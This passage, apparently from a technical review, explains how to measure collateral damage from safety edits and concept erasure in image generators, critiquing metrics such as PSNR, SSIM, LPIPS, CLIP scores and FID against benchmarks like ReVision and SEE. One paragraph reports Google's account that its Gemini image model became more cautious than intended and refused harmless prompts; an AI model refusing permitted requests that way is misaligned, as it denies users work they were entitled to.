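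Pixel error also corresponds poorly to what people see. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways: brightening it slightly, raising its contrast, blurring it, compressing it heavily, and adding black and white specks. They adjusted each version to have an MSE of about 210 on the 0–255 scale, or a PSNR of roughly 24.9 dB. The brighter and higher-contrast versions still looked good, while the blurred and compressed ones had lost detail that no adjustment could restore.

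### Local structure and learned features

Wang and colleagues proposed SSIM, the structural similarity index, to separate these cases. It compares small windows at the same position in the two pictures, typically 8 or 11 pixels wide, and averages the results. For windows x and y,

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is a window's average brightness and σ² its variance, which reflects contrast. The covariance σₓᵧ is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by values near zero. Identical windows score 1.

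If an edit brightens a window from an average of 0.5 to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the contrast and structure terms both equal 1 and SSIM is about 0.98, but PSNR is only 20 dB. SSIM was also high for the brighter photograph of the boat (0.99) and the one with higher contrast (0.92), but it was lower for the blurred version (0.71) and the compressed one (0.69).

SSIM compares fixed positions, so it handles movement badly, and editors do move things. *ConserveEdit* includes a simulated editor that shifts the whole frame by one or two pixels in 20% of its edits. People rarely notice such a shift, but it makes every sharp edge in the picture produce an error in both PSNR and SSIM. The evaluator should align the two pictures before scoring them.

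LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares features computed by a neural network instead of raw pixels. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, took networks trained for other tasks, such as recognising objects, and passed both pictures through them. At each layer l, the network computes a list of numbers f for every position in the picture, and LPIPS is

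LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1/(HₗWₗ)) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗ(x) − fₗ(y))‖²

The inner sum runs over all positions in a layer, Hₗ and Wₗ are that layer's height and width, and the outer sum adds up the layers. The evaluator first scales each list to length 1. The weights wₗ multiply the differences entry by entry. The researchers fitted these weights to the choices of people who looked at two distorted versions of a small patch and picked the one closer to the original. Lower scores mean greater similarity.

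Early layers of such networks respond to edges and textures, and later layers to larger patterns. These features react strongly to blur, which changes pixel values only a little. When Zhang and colleagues compared SSIM with one network's features, the image pairs that were close by SSIM but far apart by those features generally contained some blur. Versions of LPIPS built on different networks give different scores for the same two images, so an evaluator should state which version they used and compare scores only from the same version.

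In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) designed a score for differences larger than a change of texture but smaller than a change of subject, such as a new pose or a different number of objects. They combined the embeddings from three image encoders (CLIP, an open-source version of it called OpenCLIP, and DINO, which learns from images without captions) and adjusted the encoders to match human choices. The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two images' combined embeddings. They trained on about 20,000 sets of three generated images, each with a reference and two variations. For each set, at least six people judged which variation looked more like the reference, and all of them agreed.

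Fu and colleagues found that DreamSim depends heavily on foreground objects, although colour and layout also affect it. This makes it useful for detecting a change to a person in a scene, but less reliable for a small sign on the wall behind them. It also gives one score for the whole picture rather than a value for each position. To check the sign, an evaluator can crop both pictures to the sign and compare the crops.

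Masking is less exact for SSIM and LPIPS than for pixel error. Near the edge of the mask, SSIM windows and the pixels that influence LPIPS features include part of the blacked-out area. SSIM windows entirely inside the mask are identical in both images, so they score 1 and raise the average. If 40% of the windows fall inside the mask and the background windows average 0.80, the average over all windows is 0.88. The evaluator can avoid both problems by scoring each position and averaging only those well outside the mask.

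### The editor's noise floor

Many editors change the whole picture even when the instruction concerns a single object. *Seeing the Edit* (2026), a study of how to detect edited photographs, explains that an editor working from a written instruction regenerates the entire image and leaves a trace all over it. Detectors trained on one editor's output scored 93 to 100 on other edits by the same editor, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They scored only 41 to 70 on a different editor's edits of the same photographs. Because the trace differs between editors, an evaluator has to measure the noise floor separately for each one.

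To measure this floor, the evaluator runs the editor with an empty instruction, or one that asks for no change, and computes the usual scores with the usual masks. *Drag as Evidence* (2026) ran such a test because its method depended on an editor that preserves whatever it isn't asked to change. LongCat-Image-Edit reproduced the source pictures more faithfully than Qwen-Image-Edit, although its generator is smaller. Severe errors in the empty run suggested that the real edit might fail, but a faithful empty run did not guarantee a good edit. Faithfulness also varied from picture to picture, so the evaluator should measure the floor on many pictures, ideally including the ones that the safety edit will change.

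Subtracting the error in the empty run from the error after the edit gives an approximate correction with MSE, but not with PSNR, because decibels are logarithmic. If the background error is 0.0003 after the edit (35.2 dB) and 0.0001 in the empty run (40 dB), about 0.0002 is due to the edit. This assumes that the two sources of error are unrelated, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It is safer to treat a background as damaged only if its score falls outside the range of scores in the empty runs.

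Part of the floor comes from the way diffusion editors store pictures. They compress a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent grid, make the edit there, and expand the result, which loses fine detail. Regenerating the picture can add more change. Jiang and colleagues tested their editor with and without one extra pass of adding noise and removing it. With the SD3.5 generator, the extra pass reduced the background PSNR from 34.6 to 26.1 dB and raised LPIPS from 0.019 to 0.128. Two other generators also did worse with the extra pass. On the fourth, PSNR stayed the same and LPIPS improved slightly, so the effect of regeneration depends on the model.

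A high floor still makes the result worse for the user, who receives a picture in which every face is slightly different, so the evaluator should report the total change as well as the part above the floor. A developer can remove the floor by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the edit region, but this may leave a visible seam. The background score is then always perfect, so it no longer measures how well the editor itself preserves the background.

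Unwanted change also accumulates when an editor works in several rounds. Without a mask, *ConserveEdit* accepted more edits when it checked each new picture against the current one than when it checked against the source, but the unwanted change grew with the number of rounds.

### Damage that an average hides

Even a correctly masked score can miss serious damage, because it averages over the whole background. Suppose an edit preserves the background perfectly except for one face, which fills 1% of it and has a squared error of 0.04. The average squared error is then 0.0004, and the PSNR is about 34 dB. Faint grain across the entire background, with a difference of 0.02 in every value, gives the same PSNR. Most people would not mind the grain, but the person pictured would mind the ruined face. A PSNR of 34 dB is excellent by the usual standards. Only one of the 33 editor configurations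 that Jiang and colleagues compared on PIE-Bench averaged more.

A worst-patch check distinguishes these two cases. The evaluator divides the background into tiles, scores each one and reports the lowest score next to the average. If the face fills one tile of a hundred, that tile scores 14 dB, while the worst tile in the grainy picture still scores 34 dB. Overlapping tiles help when a face falls across a boundary. The lowest of a hundred scores will be fairly low by chance, so the evaluator should compare it with the lowest tile score in the empty runs. Separately cropping and scoring areas users are likely to care about, such as faces and legible text, also helps.

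Yi and colleagues show that a full-image average can hide large errors in a small region. They scored seven editors on 3,506 changes to document pages, such as replacing a phrase or deleting a table cell, by comparing each result with a correctly edited version. They computed every score for both the full page and the crop around the edit. The best editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, scored worse on the crop, with a PSNR of 16.7 dB compared with 24.3 dB on the full page, and an LPIPS of 0.293 compared with 0.082. The crop contains the intended change, so these figures measure the quality of the edit rather than collateral damage, but averaging over the full page would dilute damage to a small patch of background in the same way.

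The ranking of the editors can also change. On the full page, Step1X scored far better than HiDream, with an LPIPS of 0.230 against 0.400, but on the crop it scored slightly worse, at 0.507 against 0.497. A developer who chose between them by the full-page score would have learned little about the part of the page that mattered.

Averaging over many pictures causes a similar problem, especially with PSNR. An editor that scores 40 dB on one picture and 20 dB on another averages 30 dB, which is better than an editor that scores 28 dB on both. But the first editor's mean squared error (MSE) is about three times as high, and almost all of it comes from the 20 dB picture. This happened in Jiang and colleagues' results, where one version of their editor had a higher average PSNR than its rival (22.86 against 22.04 dB) but also a higher average MSE. Reporting the scores of the worst few percent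 of pictures, or the number of pictures that score below some threshold, would reveal such failures.

### ReVision's benchmark and results

Singh and colleagues' ReVision is a useful test of these methods because its purpose is to protect the background. It begins by giving the finished picture and a written policy to Gemini-3.5-Flash, a language model that also accepts images. For each forbidden item, the model returns a label, a description of the item, a description of a safe replacement, the key words for the edit, and a box around the item. LOCATEdit then computes its own mask as usual, and ReVision keeps only the part inside the box:

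final mask = LOCATEdit's mask AND box

The mask still follows the shape that LOCATEdit found instead of filling the whole box. The box stops the edit from spreading, as it did before, from the nude woman to the man standing next to her.

The benchmark has 800 pictures, half from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and half from FLUX.1-dev. They cover nudity, copyrighted characters, public figures, smoking and alcohol, and violence and weapons. In 400 of them, one forbidden item appears alone against a background. The other 400 show two or three separate items. Of these, 200 combine several forbidden items, and 200 pair one forbidden item with a harmless object, such as a bicycle or a violin. This last group is the most relevant to collateral damage, because each picture contains a specific harmless object that the edit could destroy.

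Singh and colleagues compared ReVision with LOCATEdit running without the box. They computed all scores outside the detector's box.

| Forbidden content | LPIPS: LOCATEdit | LPIPS: ReVision | PSNR (dB): LOCATEdit | PSNR (dB): ReVision | SSIM: LOCATEdit | SSIM: ReVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.021 | 0.019 | 33.68 | 35.33 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Copyrighted characters | 0.028 | 0.021 | 32.30 | 33.12 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
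| Public figures | 0.024 | 0.020 | 28.07 | 30.20 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| Violence and weapons | 0.091 | 0.020 | 24.80 | 34.30 | 0.978 | 0.997 |
| Smoking and alcohol | 0.022 | 0.018 | 32.98 | 34.98 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Scenes with several items | 0.166 | 0.058 | 18.21 | 28.01 | 0.908 | 0.986 |

The box made little difference in most scenes with a single item, where LOCATEdit's edit had no similar item to spread to. Violence and weapons were the exception. The box helped most in scenes with several items, where LPIPS fell from 0.166 to 0.058 and PSNR rose by almost 10 dB, meaning the mean squared error fell to about a tenth of its value without the box.

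### What ReVision's scores leave out

ReVision blocks edits outside the box by design, and the scores cover only the area outside the box, so the comparison mostly measures how far LOCATEdit's edits spread when nothing confines them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this. The result still shows that spreading is a serious problem in crowded scenes, but any editor confined to the same box would have scored about as well as ReVision. Their comparison with AntiMirror, a system that replaces celebrities' faces, supports this. AntiMirror confines its edits with a precise outline of the face, and its background LPIPS on the pictures of public figures was 0.021, against 0.020 for ReVision.

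ReVision's scores are not perfect, even though its edits cannot spread beyond the box. The reason is probably the noise floor, because ReVision applies the box on the latent grid and edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the whole picture is still compressed and expanded. A constant error of this kind would explain the LPIPS of about 0.02 in every single-item category. The higher value in scenes with several items may come from repeated passes, because ReVision edits one item after another. It may also come from the scoring, if the evaluator excluded only one box at a time and counted edits in the other boxes as background change. Running the editor on the same pictures with an empty instruction would help test these explanations.

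The scores also don't measure damage to innocent content inside the box. If the box around a man with a gun includes part of a child standing next to him, ReVision could distort the child's face without affecting any number in the table. Such cases are rare in the benchmark because its prompts specify evenly spaced items that don't overlap or interact, but real pictures often show people embracing, fighting or standing in front of each other. Singh and colleagues also had no human-drawn boxes to compare theirs with, and they report no measure of how accurate the boxes are.

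For damage inside the box, the ReVision paper refers readers to its example pictures and human study, but the study tested only whether people could recognise forbidden content. Thirty-five computer science students looked at 36 pictures, 18 original and 18 edited, and said whether each contained one of the five forbidden kinds. They recognised forbidden content in 602 of 630 judgments of the originals and 97 of 630 judgments of the edited pictures. The second count falls to 64 if answers that named only a general type, such as "superhero", are excluded. This is good evidence that ReVision reduces residual harm, although 18 edited pictures is a small sample, even with 35 viewers. It provides no evidence about collateral damage, because no student saw both versions of the same picture or was asked whether harmless content, such as the bicycle, was still there.

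All 800 pictures in the benchmark were meant to contain something forbidden, so the results also cannot show how often a harmless picture would be flagged and repainted. The detection test doesn't measure this either, because it checks only whether the detector found the intended item and does not penalise false alarms.

Evaluators could use the 200 pictures with a harmless object to answer more of these questions than Singh and colleagues did. Before any editing, people could outline the forbidden item and the harmless object in each picture. An evaluator could then separately score the harmless object and the part of the box outside the forbidden item's outline, where nothing prevents ReVision from causing damage. New pictures in which the forbidden item and the harmless object overlap would make the test much harder.

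## Measuring whether an edited image still shows what it should

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare two pictures position by position, so they measure how much an edit changed. They don't measure which people and things are still in the picture, which is what users mostly care about.

Suppose a picture contains a fence with white pickets and black gaps of equal width. If an editor moves the fence sideways by one picket's width, nearly every white pixel turns black and vice versa. The PSNR over the fence falls almost to 0 dB, although the fence is intact. But an edit that changes a bystander's small face into someone else's may barely lower the PSNR.

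### Comparing embeddings

CLIP image similarity compares the CLIP embeddings of the two pictures:

CLIP-I = cos(E(original), E(edited))

where E is CLIP's image encoder. CLIP learned by matching pictures to captions, so its embeddings mostly reflect the things captions mention. Moving the fence should barely affect the score, while replacing it with a hedge should lower it. Captions rarely describe a stranger's features or a small object in the background, so CLIP often misses changes to these. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, add that similarity scores cannot reliably check numbers or positions, such as whether a picture has two balloons or three.

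DINO similarity uses the same formula with a different encoder, D:

DINO-I = cos(D(original), D(edited))

Because DINO was trained without captions, its embeddings hold more detail about shape and structure. It can detect when an edit replaces one dog with another, even though a caption would call both "a dog". However, it can also penalise harmless changes in pose or layout.

DINO and CLIP scores can rank editors differently. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing*, Zhan, Gu and Fang (2026) compared editors that change the mood of a picture while keeping its content. InstructPix2Pix, which follows written instructions, averaged higher on DINO than their own editor, ROI-ReFT (0.948 versus 0.862), but lower on CLIP (0.739 versus 0.819). They selected the 400 test requests after the fact, so the figures are weak evidence about the editors, but the different rankings are a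 good reason to report both scores.

DINO and CLIP scores are also on different scales. In the same test, the older editor SDEdit scored 0.159 on DINO and 0.544 on CLIP. By DINO's measure, its pictures had little in common with the originals, so a CLIP similarity of 0.54 doesn't necessarily mean that about half the content survived.

A successful edit lowers both scores because the original image contains the harmful content. Blacking out the edited region only partly fixes this, because the encoder turns the whole picture into one list of numbers and the black patch affects all of them. As with DreamSim, it is better to compare crops of the part that should survive, such as the man beside the nude woman.

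### Comparing the picture with a description

The CLIP score compares the edited picture with a text instead:

CLIP-T = cos(E(edited), T(description))

where T is CLIP's text encoder. This score doesn't need an original picture, and it doesn't penalise an edit for replacing one dog with another if the user only asked for a dog. The evaluator has to choose the description carefully. The user's prompt may ask for the forbidden content, in which case an editor that leaves the harm in place would score best. A description of the safe picture, such as "a clothed woman with a man", avoids this.

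CLIP-T doesn't measure whether an edit preserves details missing from the description. If the original image shows a man holding a violin and the description doesn't mention the violin, an edit can remove it without lowering the score. A longer description covers more details, but each then has less influence on the score.

A related score, CLIP directional similarity, compares the change in the picture with the change in the text:

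CLIP-Dir = cos(E(edited) − E(original), T(safe) − T(unsafe))

Zang and colleagues consider it arguably the most important metric for editors that follow instructions. If an edit clothes the woman but also replaces the man, the image also moves in a direction the text doesn't describe, so the score should fall. But cosine similarity ignores length, so an edit that only half clothes her could score as well as one that clothes her fully.

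### The contrastive CLIP score

Singh and colleagues used a contrastive score to test whether ReVision had removed forbidden content:

Δ(picture) = CLIP(picture, safe description) − CLIP(picture, unsafe description)

A positive value means that the picture is closer to the safe description than to the unsafe one. The gain is the increase in this value from before an edit to after it. Part of the gain comes from lower similarity to the unsafe description, and the rest from higher similarity to the safe one.

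| Forbidden content | Δ before | Δ after | Gain | Fall in similarity to unsafe description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | −0.089 | +0.078 | 0.167 | 0.138 |
| Public figures | −0.060 | +0.153 | 0.213 | 0.115 |
| Copyrighted characters | −0.074 | +0.061 | 0.135 | 0.077 |
| Violence and weapons | −0.122 | +0.020 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Smoking and alcohol | −0.100 | −0.090 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Scenes with several items | −0.040 | +0.019 | 0.059 | 0.046 |

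The gain is a poor measure of preserved content. A blank picture resembles neither description, so its Δ would probably be near zero. Replacing the weapons pictures with blank ones would then give a gain of about 0.12, close to the 0.142 that ReVision achieved while keeping the scene. The evaluator should therefore report similarity to the safe description separately. That similarity rose by 0.067 for the weapons pictures, and a blank picture would presumably have lowered it.

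Smoking is the only category where the score hardly changed. Singh and colleagues think this is because a cigarette covers few pixels, so even a successful removal would barely change the CLIP score. This is plausible, but the score would also have barely changed if ReVision had left the cigarettes in place. Their other tests don't show which happened, because they ran specialised detectors for nudity, copyrighted characters and celebrities but not for smoking, and they report the human study only as a single total. They also acknowledge that image generators sometimes fail to draw small held objects, so some of the originals may not have contained a cigarette.

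The starting value is also odd, because at −0.100 the smoking pictures matched the unsafe description over the safe one by about as much as the nude pictures did. If cigarettes barely affect the score, most of that gap must come from something else, perhaps the wording of the two descriptions. An evaluator could test this by taking pictures that people have confirmed contain a cigarette, having someone paint it out by hand, and scoring both versions. If Δ again moves only from about −0.10 to −0.09, the metric doesn't detect cigarettes. If it rises well above zero, ReVision probably failed to remove the cigarettes.

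A metric that can't detect a missing cigarette probably can't detect a missing hearing aid or wedding ring either. High similarity after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit left small harmless objects in place.

### Checking that a person is still the same person

Face-identity similarity uses an encoder that developers train to give photographs of one person similar embeddings and photographs of different people dissimilar ones. ArcFace is a common choice. With F as the encoder,

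ID = cos(F(face in original), F(face in edited))

*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports this score alongside LPIPS for several face editors. When adding a smile, Boundary and SwiftEdit tied on LPIPS at 0.251, but Boundary scored 0.564 on identity and SwiftEdit only 0.358. When enlarging the nose, SwiftEdit had the better LPIPS (0.208 against 0.270) but again the worse identity score (0.412 against 0.545), so an evaluator who relied on LPIPS would have preferred the editor that preserved the person's identity less well.

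Some of that drop may be unavoidable, since a new nose changes a face. But a safety edit should not change a bystander's face at all, so any drop beyond the noise floor is damage. He et al. measured such a floor by reconstructing the pictures without editing them, and got an identity score of 0.943.

In a scene with several people, the evaluator has to match each face in the original to the face in the same place in the edited image and score each person separately. If the software finds no face where there used to be one, that counts as a lost identity, because leaving the case out of the average would hide the worst damage. Scores for small or turned faces are unreliable, and the score doesn't cover clothes, hands or posture.

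A safety edit should remove a forbidden celebrity's identity, so that removal belongs in a separate column from collateral damage. Singh and colleagues measured it with a celebrity detector, whose confidence in the four targeted people fell to zero from between 0.87 and 1.00. A celebrity detector recognises only famous people, so it can't measure damage to an unknown bystander.

For other attributes, such as age or hair, He and colleagues propose the editing precision ratio:

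EPR = average change in the target attribute / average change in the other attributes

The score is the intended change divided by the side effects, with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. A separate classifier measures each attribute. SwiftEdit scored 3.359 on smiles and Boundary 1.231, the reverse of their order on identity. A stronger change to the target raises the score, so an edit that doubles both the intended change and the side effects keeps the same score. To measure collateral damage, the evaluator should report the denominator alone.

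### Checking objects one by one

An object-level check looks for specific items instead of computing a single similarity score. The evaluator lists what the edited image should still contain, runs a recognition program to check for each item, and reports the share detected.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, used such a check on methods that stop an image generator from imitating a particular artist. These methods should remove the artist's brushwork but keep the requested scene. The researchers listed the entities in each prompt and used CLIP to rank possible labels for each picture. They counted an entity as preserved if its name or an accepted synonym was among the top eight labels. They tested seven artists, with three prompts per artist and five random seeds per prompt.

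CAPE, the paper's own method, preserved 97.5% of the entities. Of the seven others, MACE preserved 97.3%, FMN 96.8%, SPEED 95.9%, and ESD-u, SELECT and ESD-x between 93% and 94%. P2P came last with 90.0%. With 105 pictures per method, the gap between CAPE and MACE is about a quarter of one picture's score, too small to show that either is better.

P2P's result casts doubt on the measure. P2P removed the least style of all the methods, so its pictures were probably the closest to the originals, yet its entity score was the lowest. Heavy brushwork may make objects hard for CLIP to recognise, and the other methods may have raised the score by removing it. If so, the originals might also have scored around 90%. Zhang and colleagues give no score for unedited pictures, so we can't tell from their figures how many entities each method lost.

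An evaluator can avoid this by checking the original first:

share kept = entities found in both pictures / entities found in the original

Suppose the prompt asked for a man, a bicycle, a bench, a dog and a street sign, and the recogniser finds all but the dog in the original image. If it finds the man, the bench and the sign after the edit, the share kept is 3/4. The dog doesn't count against the edit because the generator left it out. The list of things to check should also include those that appear in the original but not in the prompt, because an edit can destroy them too. Recognisers make mistakes, so the evaluator should also compute the share kept after an edit with an empty instruction. If that is 95%, a result of 94% after the safety edit is no evidence of damage.

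Zhang and colleagues' measure checks only whether the listed objects are present. They note that it can't verify the background layout or how the objects relate to each other. For edits that restyle the whole picture, they suggest another score. They generate references showing the same content in several other styles, then measure the LPIPS distance from these references to the original picture and to the edited one. The first distance comes mostly from differences in style, so a larger second distance suggests that content was lost.

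*FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier question-answering method, TIFA, which breaks a prompt into small units of meaning, turns each into a question, and puts the questions to a model that can process images. The questions can cover colours, numbers and positions as well as whether objects are present.

The FAGER method adds some useful rules. Each question should test one thing and depend on the others as little as possible. If the model answering the questions is unsure that an object is an apple, "Is the apple on the table?" lowers the image's score a second time for the same uncertainty, so the question should be whether the main object is on the table. The model must rely on what is visible and may answer "unknown", which earns half a point. For a safety edit, it is better to count unknowns separately. If the model could read a sign in the original image but answers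 "unknown" after the edit, the edit has probably blurred the sign, and half a point would understate the loss.

### Factual accuracy

A picture can contain everything the user asked for and still be wrong. Lim and colleagues give the example of the Statue of Liberty in 1890, which should be copper-brown because its green coating had not yet formed. A green statue would still be the right object in the right place, so neither CLIP nor checking against a list of entities would detect the error.

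One study paired real reference pictures with generated ones to test how well automatic scores handle the facts a prompt implies. A score passed if it rated the real picture at least as high as the generated one. VQAScore, which is based on a model's answer to whether the picture matches the prompt, passed on only 37% to 53% of the pairs in five datasets. FAGER, which uses a language model and reference pictures to list the implied facts and then checks each one, passed on 73% to 97%.

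They also used FAGER's feedback to correct pictures from the generator FLUX.1-dev. For pictures of commercial products, the factual score rose from 62 to 88 out of 100. FAGER both guided and scored the corrections, so the true improvement may be smaller. The average CLIP score across all five datasets barely changed, falling from 30.92 to 30.78. If CLIP scores don't reflect factual corrections, they are unlikely to reflect factual errors introduced by a safety edit.

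The best-known case of such damage is from February 2024, when Google paused the generation of pictures of people in its Gemini app. Google's own account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused harmless prompts. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the resulting images included racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and female popes. A similarity score would not have caught the error, because a picture of a woman in papal robes still matches the word "pope" well.

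Wan and colleagues measured this kind of error later in 2024. They drew their 756 historical records from Wikipedia with a language model's help. Two people checked a sample and found that 92.5% of the racial labels were correct. Another program detected the faces in each generated picture and sorted them into seven racial groups.

Their accuracy score is the share of groups correctly shown or left out, which makes it lenient. If everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, five of the seven groups are right and the score is 71%. DALL-E 3's score fell by about eight points with a diversity instruction, which means roughly 0.6 more wrong groups per picture.

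Wan and colleagues also found that accuracy rose to between 68.6% and 69.5%, depending on the diversity instruction, when a language model first looked up the participants on Wikipedia and added the facts to the prompt. That is higher than the 64.9% DALL-E 3 scored without any diversity instruction, so rewriting a prompt does not necessarily make the picture less accurate.

Friedrich and colleagues tested nine generators in 2025 with 60 short prompts, 40 of which implied a particular gender or race, such as "pope" or "samurai". They measured precision, the share of the groups shown that were appropriate to the prompt. Nearly all the generators, including DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 3, rarely added inappropriate groups, though Adobe Firefly did so more often. The more common fault was too little variety for prompts such as "farmer". In a further test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, results were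 best when a language model decided which attributes could vary and then rewrote each prompt. A vision-language model labelled the people in all the images, so its biases may affect the scores.

For broader scenes, evaluators may not have a reliable record to compare against. *Synthetic History* (2025), which covers general activities across whole historical periods, uses a language model's estimates of who would have taken part and calls them a coarse approximation. A low score could therefore come from an error in the picture or in the estimate.

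Image generators also make factual errors about things other than people. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* (2026) puts the share of romanticised pasture scenes at 94%. An evaluator would have to run the same requests with and without prompt rewriting and compare the factual scores to learn whether rewriting causes an error like this. The evaluator would also have to repeat the test as generators improve. On FAGER's history prompts, Google's newer Nano Banana Pro scored 88 and FLUX.1-dev scored 75, so DALL-E 3's results from 2024 are a poor guide to how much rewriting reduces factual accuracy today.

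The following table matches each kind of content to a score that can detect its loss.

| Content | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| General subject of the scene | CLIP image similarity |
| Shape and structure of large objects | DINO similarity |
| Main content of a written request | CLIP similarity to a safe description |
| Identity of a bystander | Face-identity similarity, one person at a time |
| A particular object | Object-level check, on a crop if the object is small |
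| Colours, numbers and positions | Question answering, one question per detail |
| Historical or scientific facts | Questions based on an outside record |

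## Measuring damage to unrelated requests when the model itself is changed

The scores described so far compare an edited picture with the one it replaced. Concept erasure changes the model itself, so there is no such pair to compare. It can also damage the output for any later request, including requests from users who never wanted the erased concept. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the damage from a sample of requests.

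Even a low rate of damage can affect many requests, as with a filter's false positives. If one request in 1,000 is for the erased concept and the edit spoils 1% of the others, it ruins about ten harmless pictures for every request it should have stopped.

### Running the test

The evaluator first divides possible requests into an erase set, which contains the target concept and its variants, and a preserve set, which contains everything else. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, which introduces the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE), gives the example of erasing "cup". The erase set includes "small red cup" and "wooden cup", while the preserve set includes "wine glass", "bowl" and "bicycle". The boundary is harder to draw for harmful concepts. A developer who erases "gun" has to decide whether the model should still generate water pistols and holsters. It is best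 to decide before seeing any results, because afterwards the developer may be tempted to excuse each lost concept as part of the target.

The evaluator then gives the preserve-set prompts to the edited and unedited models, using the same seeds for both. A verifier, which is a recognition program or a model that answers questions about images, checks whether each picture shows what the prompt asked for. Preserve accuracy is the share that do:

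preserve accuracy = preserve-set pictures showing the requested concept / all preserve-set pictures

The unedited model also has to be scored, because only the drop from its score counts as damage. Using the same seeds for both models also allows a stricter measure, the number of pictures that were right before the edit and wrong after it. If an edit breaks ten pictures in a hundred and fixes four others, preserve accuracy falls by only six points, although ten users would get a worse picture.

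Finally, the evaluator plots accuracy against distance from the erased concept, because an overall average can't distinguish damage to similar concepts from damage to the whole model. SEE measures distance both by the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the erased concept and the tested phrase, and by the number of attributes that have to change to turn one into the other, so "red car" is one step from "small red car". A harmless edit would give a flat line at the unedited model's level. A dip near the erased concept means that the edit affected similar concepts, and a line that is low everywhere means that it damaged the model in general.

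Distance between phrases is an imperfect guide to what an edit will damage. "Gun" and "camera" have little in common as words, but people hold both up and point them at things. An evaluator should therefore also choose neighbours that look like the target or appear in similar scenes.

### FID and the loss of near neighbours

Papers on concept erasure often report FID, the Fréchet inception distance, on pictures generated from everyday captions. Heusel and colleagues introduced this score in 2017. An image-recognition network called Inception converts every picture in two collections into a list of features, and FID compares the averages and the spread of those features:

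FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature lists of the two collections. The covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ give how much each feature varies and which features vary together, and Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better, and 0 means the two collections have the same averages and covariances. The second collection may be real photographs or the unedited model's pictures.

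With only one feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where σ is the standard deviation. This version shows why FID on a broad collection is insensitive to local damage. Suppose the feature has a standard deviation of 10, and an edit shifts it by 10 in the 1% of pictures that show a near neighbour of the erased concept. The average moves by only 0.1 and the standard deviation by about 0.05, so FID is roughly 0.012. If the collection contained only pictures of that neighbour, the same damage would give an FID of 100. The shift in the average is proportional to the neighbour's share of the collection, but FID squares that shift, so its contribution to the score shrinks with the square of the share.

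In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note that most everyday captions have little to do with the erased concept, so FID and CLIP scores on them mainly reflect general usability. After erasing "gun" from Stable Diffusion, they also checked three harmless objects. The table shows three of the existing methods they tested. ESD retrains the generator to steer away from the concept, UCE recalculates some of its weights directly, and Co-Erasing uses reference pictures as well as words.

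| Method | FID on everyday captions | Phone kept | Camera kept | Umbrella kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | Not reported | 98.0% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| ESD | 31.76 | 79.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% |
| UCE | 35.56 | 93.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Co-Erasing | 35.94 | 53.1% | 39.7% | 55.6% |

ESD has a better FID than UCE but loses far more cameras. UCE and Co-Erasing have almost the same FID, yet Co-Erasing keeps fewer than half as many cameras. Li and colleagues think that methods that use reference pictures can pick up shapes and settings from them and then suppress other things with those features. The percentages appear to rest on about 50 to 65 pictures per object, so small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 50 points. Li and colleagues' own method did best on both measures, but this is weaker evidence because they designed the neighbour test alongside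 it.

FID is still useful if the evaluator computes it separately for each neighbour. It can then detect blurring or distortion that a verifier would miss because the verifier only checks whether the object is there.

### The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark

SEE covers 79 everyday objects in 11 groups, such as vehicles, furniture and kitchen items. Each object appears alone and with every combination of up to three attributes: size (small, medium, large), colour (red, green, blue) and material (wooden, rubber, metallic). This gives 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. Each model produces four pictures per prompt, or 20,224 altogether.

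The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked the pictures with four verifiers. They used CLIP to choose the best label for each picture, and asked three models that answer questions about images (Qwen2.5-VL, BLIP and Florence-2) whether the concept was present. The table gives the range across the four verifiers. The last column comes from a separate test of attribute leakage, in which an attribute of the erased object appears on another object.

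| Method | Preserve accuracy | Attribute appears on the other object |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 91.8–92.2% | 35.0–36.2% |
| UCE | 64.9–67.5% | 52.1–53.6% |
| RECE | 57.6–60.3% | 57.3–58.1% |
| MACE | 55.5–57.9% | 58.9–59.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 54.9–56.8% | 60.0–61.0% |
| ESD | 53.4–55.6% | 60.9–62.0% |
| SPM | 53.0–55.1% | 61.1–62.3% |

Even the best method, UCE, failed on about a third of the requests it should have left alone. The recognition programs used as verifiers agreed to within three points for every method, so the loss is unlikely to come from a flaw in one of them. Tests of four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 gave similar results. But all three versions are old, and newer generators may respond differently to the same edits.

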